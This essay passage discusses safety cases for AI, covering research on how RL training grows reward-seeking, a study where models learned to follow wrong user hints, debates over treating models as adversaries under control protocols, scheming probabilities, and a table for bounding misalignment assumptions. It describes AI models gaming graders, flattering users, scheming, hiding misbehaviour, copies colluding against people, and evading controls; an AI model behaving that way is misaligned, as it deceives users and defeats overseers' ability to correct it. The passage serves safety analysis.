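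Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a small language model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each prompt included a user's hint, but the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint in the final test. The equation closely matched the measured change.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood, introduces a broader framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. The framework measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that developers can change the pressure responsible instead of only suppressing its results. *Physics of RL* uses a simplified mathematical model to suggest that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. This is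 plausible because working out what the grader rewards can help on every task, unlike a trick that works on only one kind.

If this research succeeds, developers could replace part of the assumption about misalignment with analysis, much as engineers replaced part of the assumed pipe break. They could predict how reward-seeking will grow in a planned training run, measure it at several stages, and change the tasks if it grows too fast. In *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), Apollo Research gives a similar reason for making the causes of scheming its first priority: tests of today's models "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do".

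The evidence that the engineering conditions hold is much weaker for AI than for pipes. Engineers can calculate how long a crack must be before a pipe breaks, but nobody knows what level of reward-seeking would lead to a catastrophe. The Price equation tracks only the traits that someone has thought to measure. A developer could reasonably analyse reward-seeking and still assume that the model has some other harmful aim.

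### Whether safety engineering is the right model

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, one of van der Weij's co-authors, doubts that AI developers should take safety engineering as their main model. Aircraft and reactors are hard to make safe largely because they contain so many parts, but engineers understand and can test most of those parts. An AI system may have a simple overall design but rely on a few components that nobody understands. The risks that concern Shlegeris also involve an adversary, either a person or the AI itself, and methods for writing safety cases that account for adversaries are still experimental.

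One reply is that developers cannot rule out a hostile model with current knowledge, and that alignment research exists to change this. On this view, the comparison with aircraft is useful because it shows how far AI falls short of the usual standard. Shlegeris accepted that a safety case could, in theory, avoid treating the AI as an adversary. But the developer would then need good evidence about the model's aims, which research on the mechanism would have to supply.

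His objection is strong against borrowed numbers and methods that treat failures as random. It is weaker against the basic form of a safety case, because claims, arguments and evidence can describe an opponent as well as a physical fault such as corrosion.

Ryan Greenblatt, who has worked with Shlegeris on controlling untrusted models, worries that researchers who try to write a safety case may start looking for reasons why their model is safe. Charles Haddon-Cave made much the same criticism of British military safety cases after the Nimrod accident. Greenblatt also sees little value in tests that would support a safety case if they went well but change nobody's plans if they went badly. He prefers reports that describe the risk, especially where a company would probably go ahead anyway.

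Joshua Clymer, who led the writing of the example misuse case, expects most of the benefit of safety cases to come from clearer thinking. Working on them led him to consider a fault too rare to appear in tests, which might turn one copy of a model against people and then spread as that copy persuaded the others. This benefit is real, but Clymer got it by asking how the argument could fail. A company could encourage the same habit by assigning some staff to look for flaws in the case, and by deciding before each test what it would do if the result were bad.

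Greenblatt also doubts that a developer could reduce the risk enough. He could imagine unusually favourable evidence lowering the probability of scheming only to about 3 per cent. To reach 0.25 per cent, roughly the level of existential risk he would accept, the developer would have to reduce the risk about twelvefold by other means. He thinks there may be a 40 per cent chance that even a tenfold reduction from controls is impractical for very powerful models. These are personal estimates, but they suggest that neither evidence about the model's aims nor protection against assumed bad aims would be enough alone.

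### What a developer could label, bound and keep analysing

A developer could still make both assumptions useful by recording their limits:

| | Every misuse safeguard fails | The model is misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| Label | That the case gives safeguards no credit, and which capability tests it relies on | How often the model misbehaves, how well it hides this, and whether copies cooperate |
| Bound | The harm an unprotected model would add, including through people who would not otherwise have tried | The model's permissions, spending and number of copies |
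| Keep analysing | New tools, changes in who attacks, and the safeguards themselves once the model adds much harm | Reward-seeking and other traits during training, and new ways around the controls |
| Reopen the case if | The added harm could exceed the limit | A measured trait rises sharply, a control fails, or the model gets new access |

The entries about reopening the case work best when the developer chooses numbers beforehand. Suppose the developer measures a grader gap of 20 points early in training and commits to pausing the run if the gap reaches 40. The threshold of 40 would be a convention, since nobody knows what gap is dangerous. But if the gap later reached 45, the developer would have to investigate before continuing, and couldn't decide after seeing the result that 45 was acceptable.
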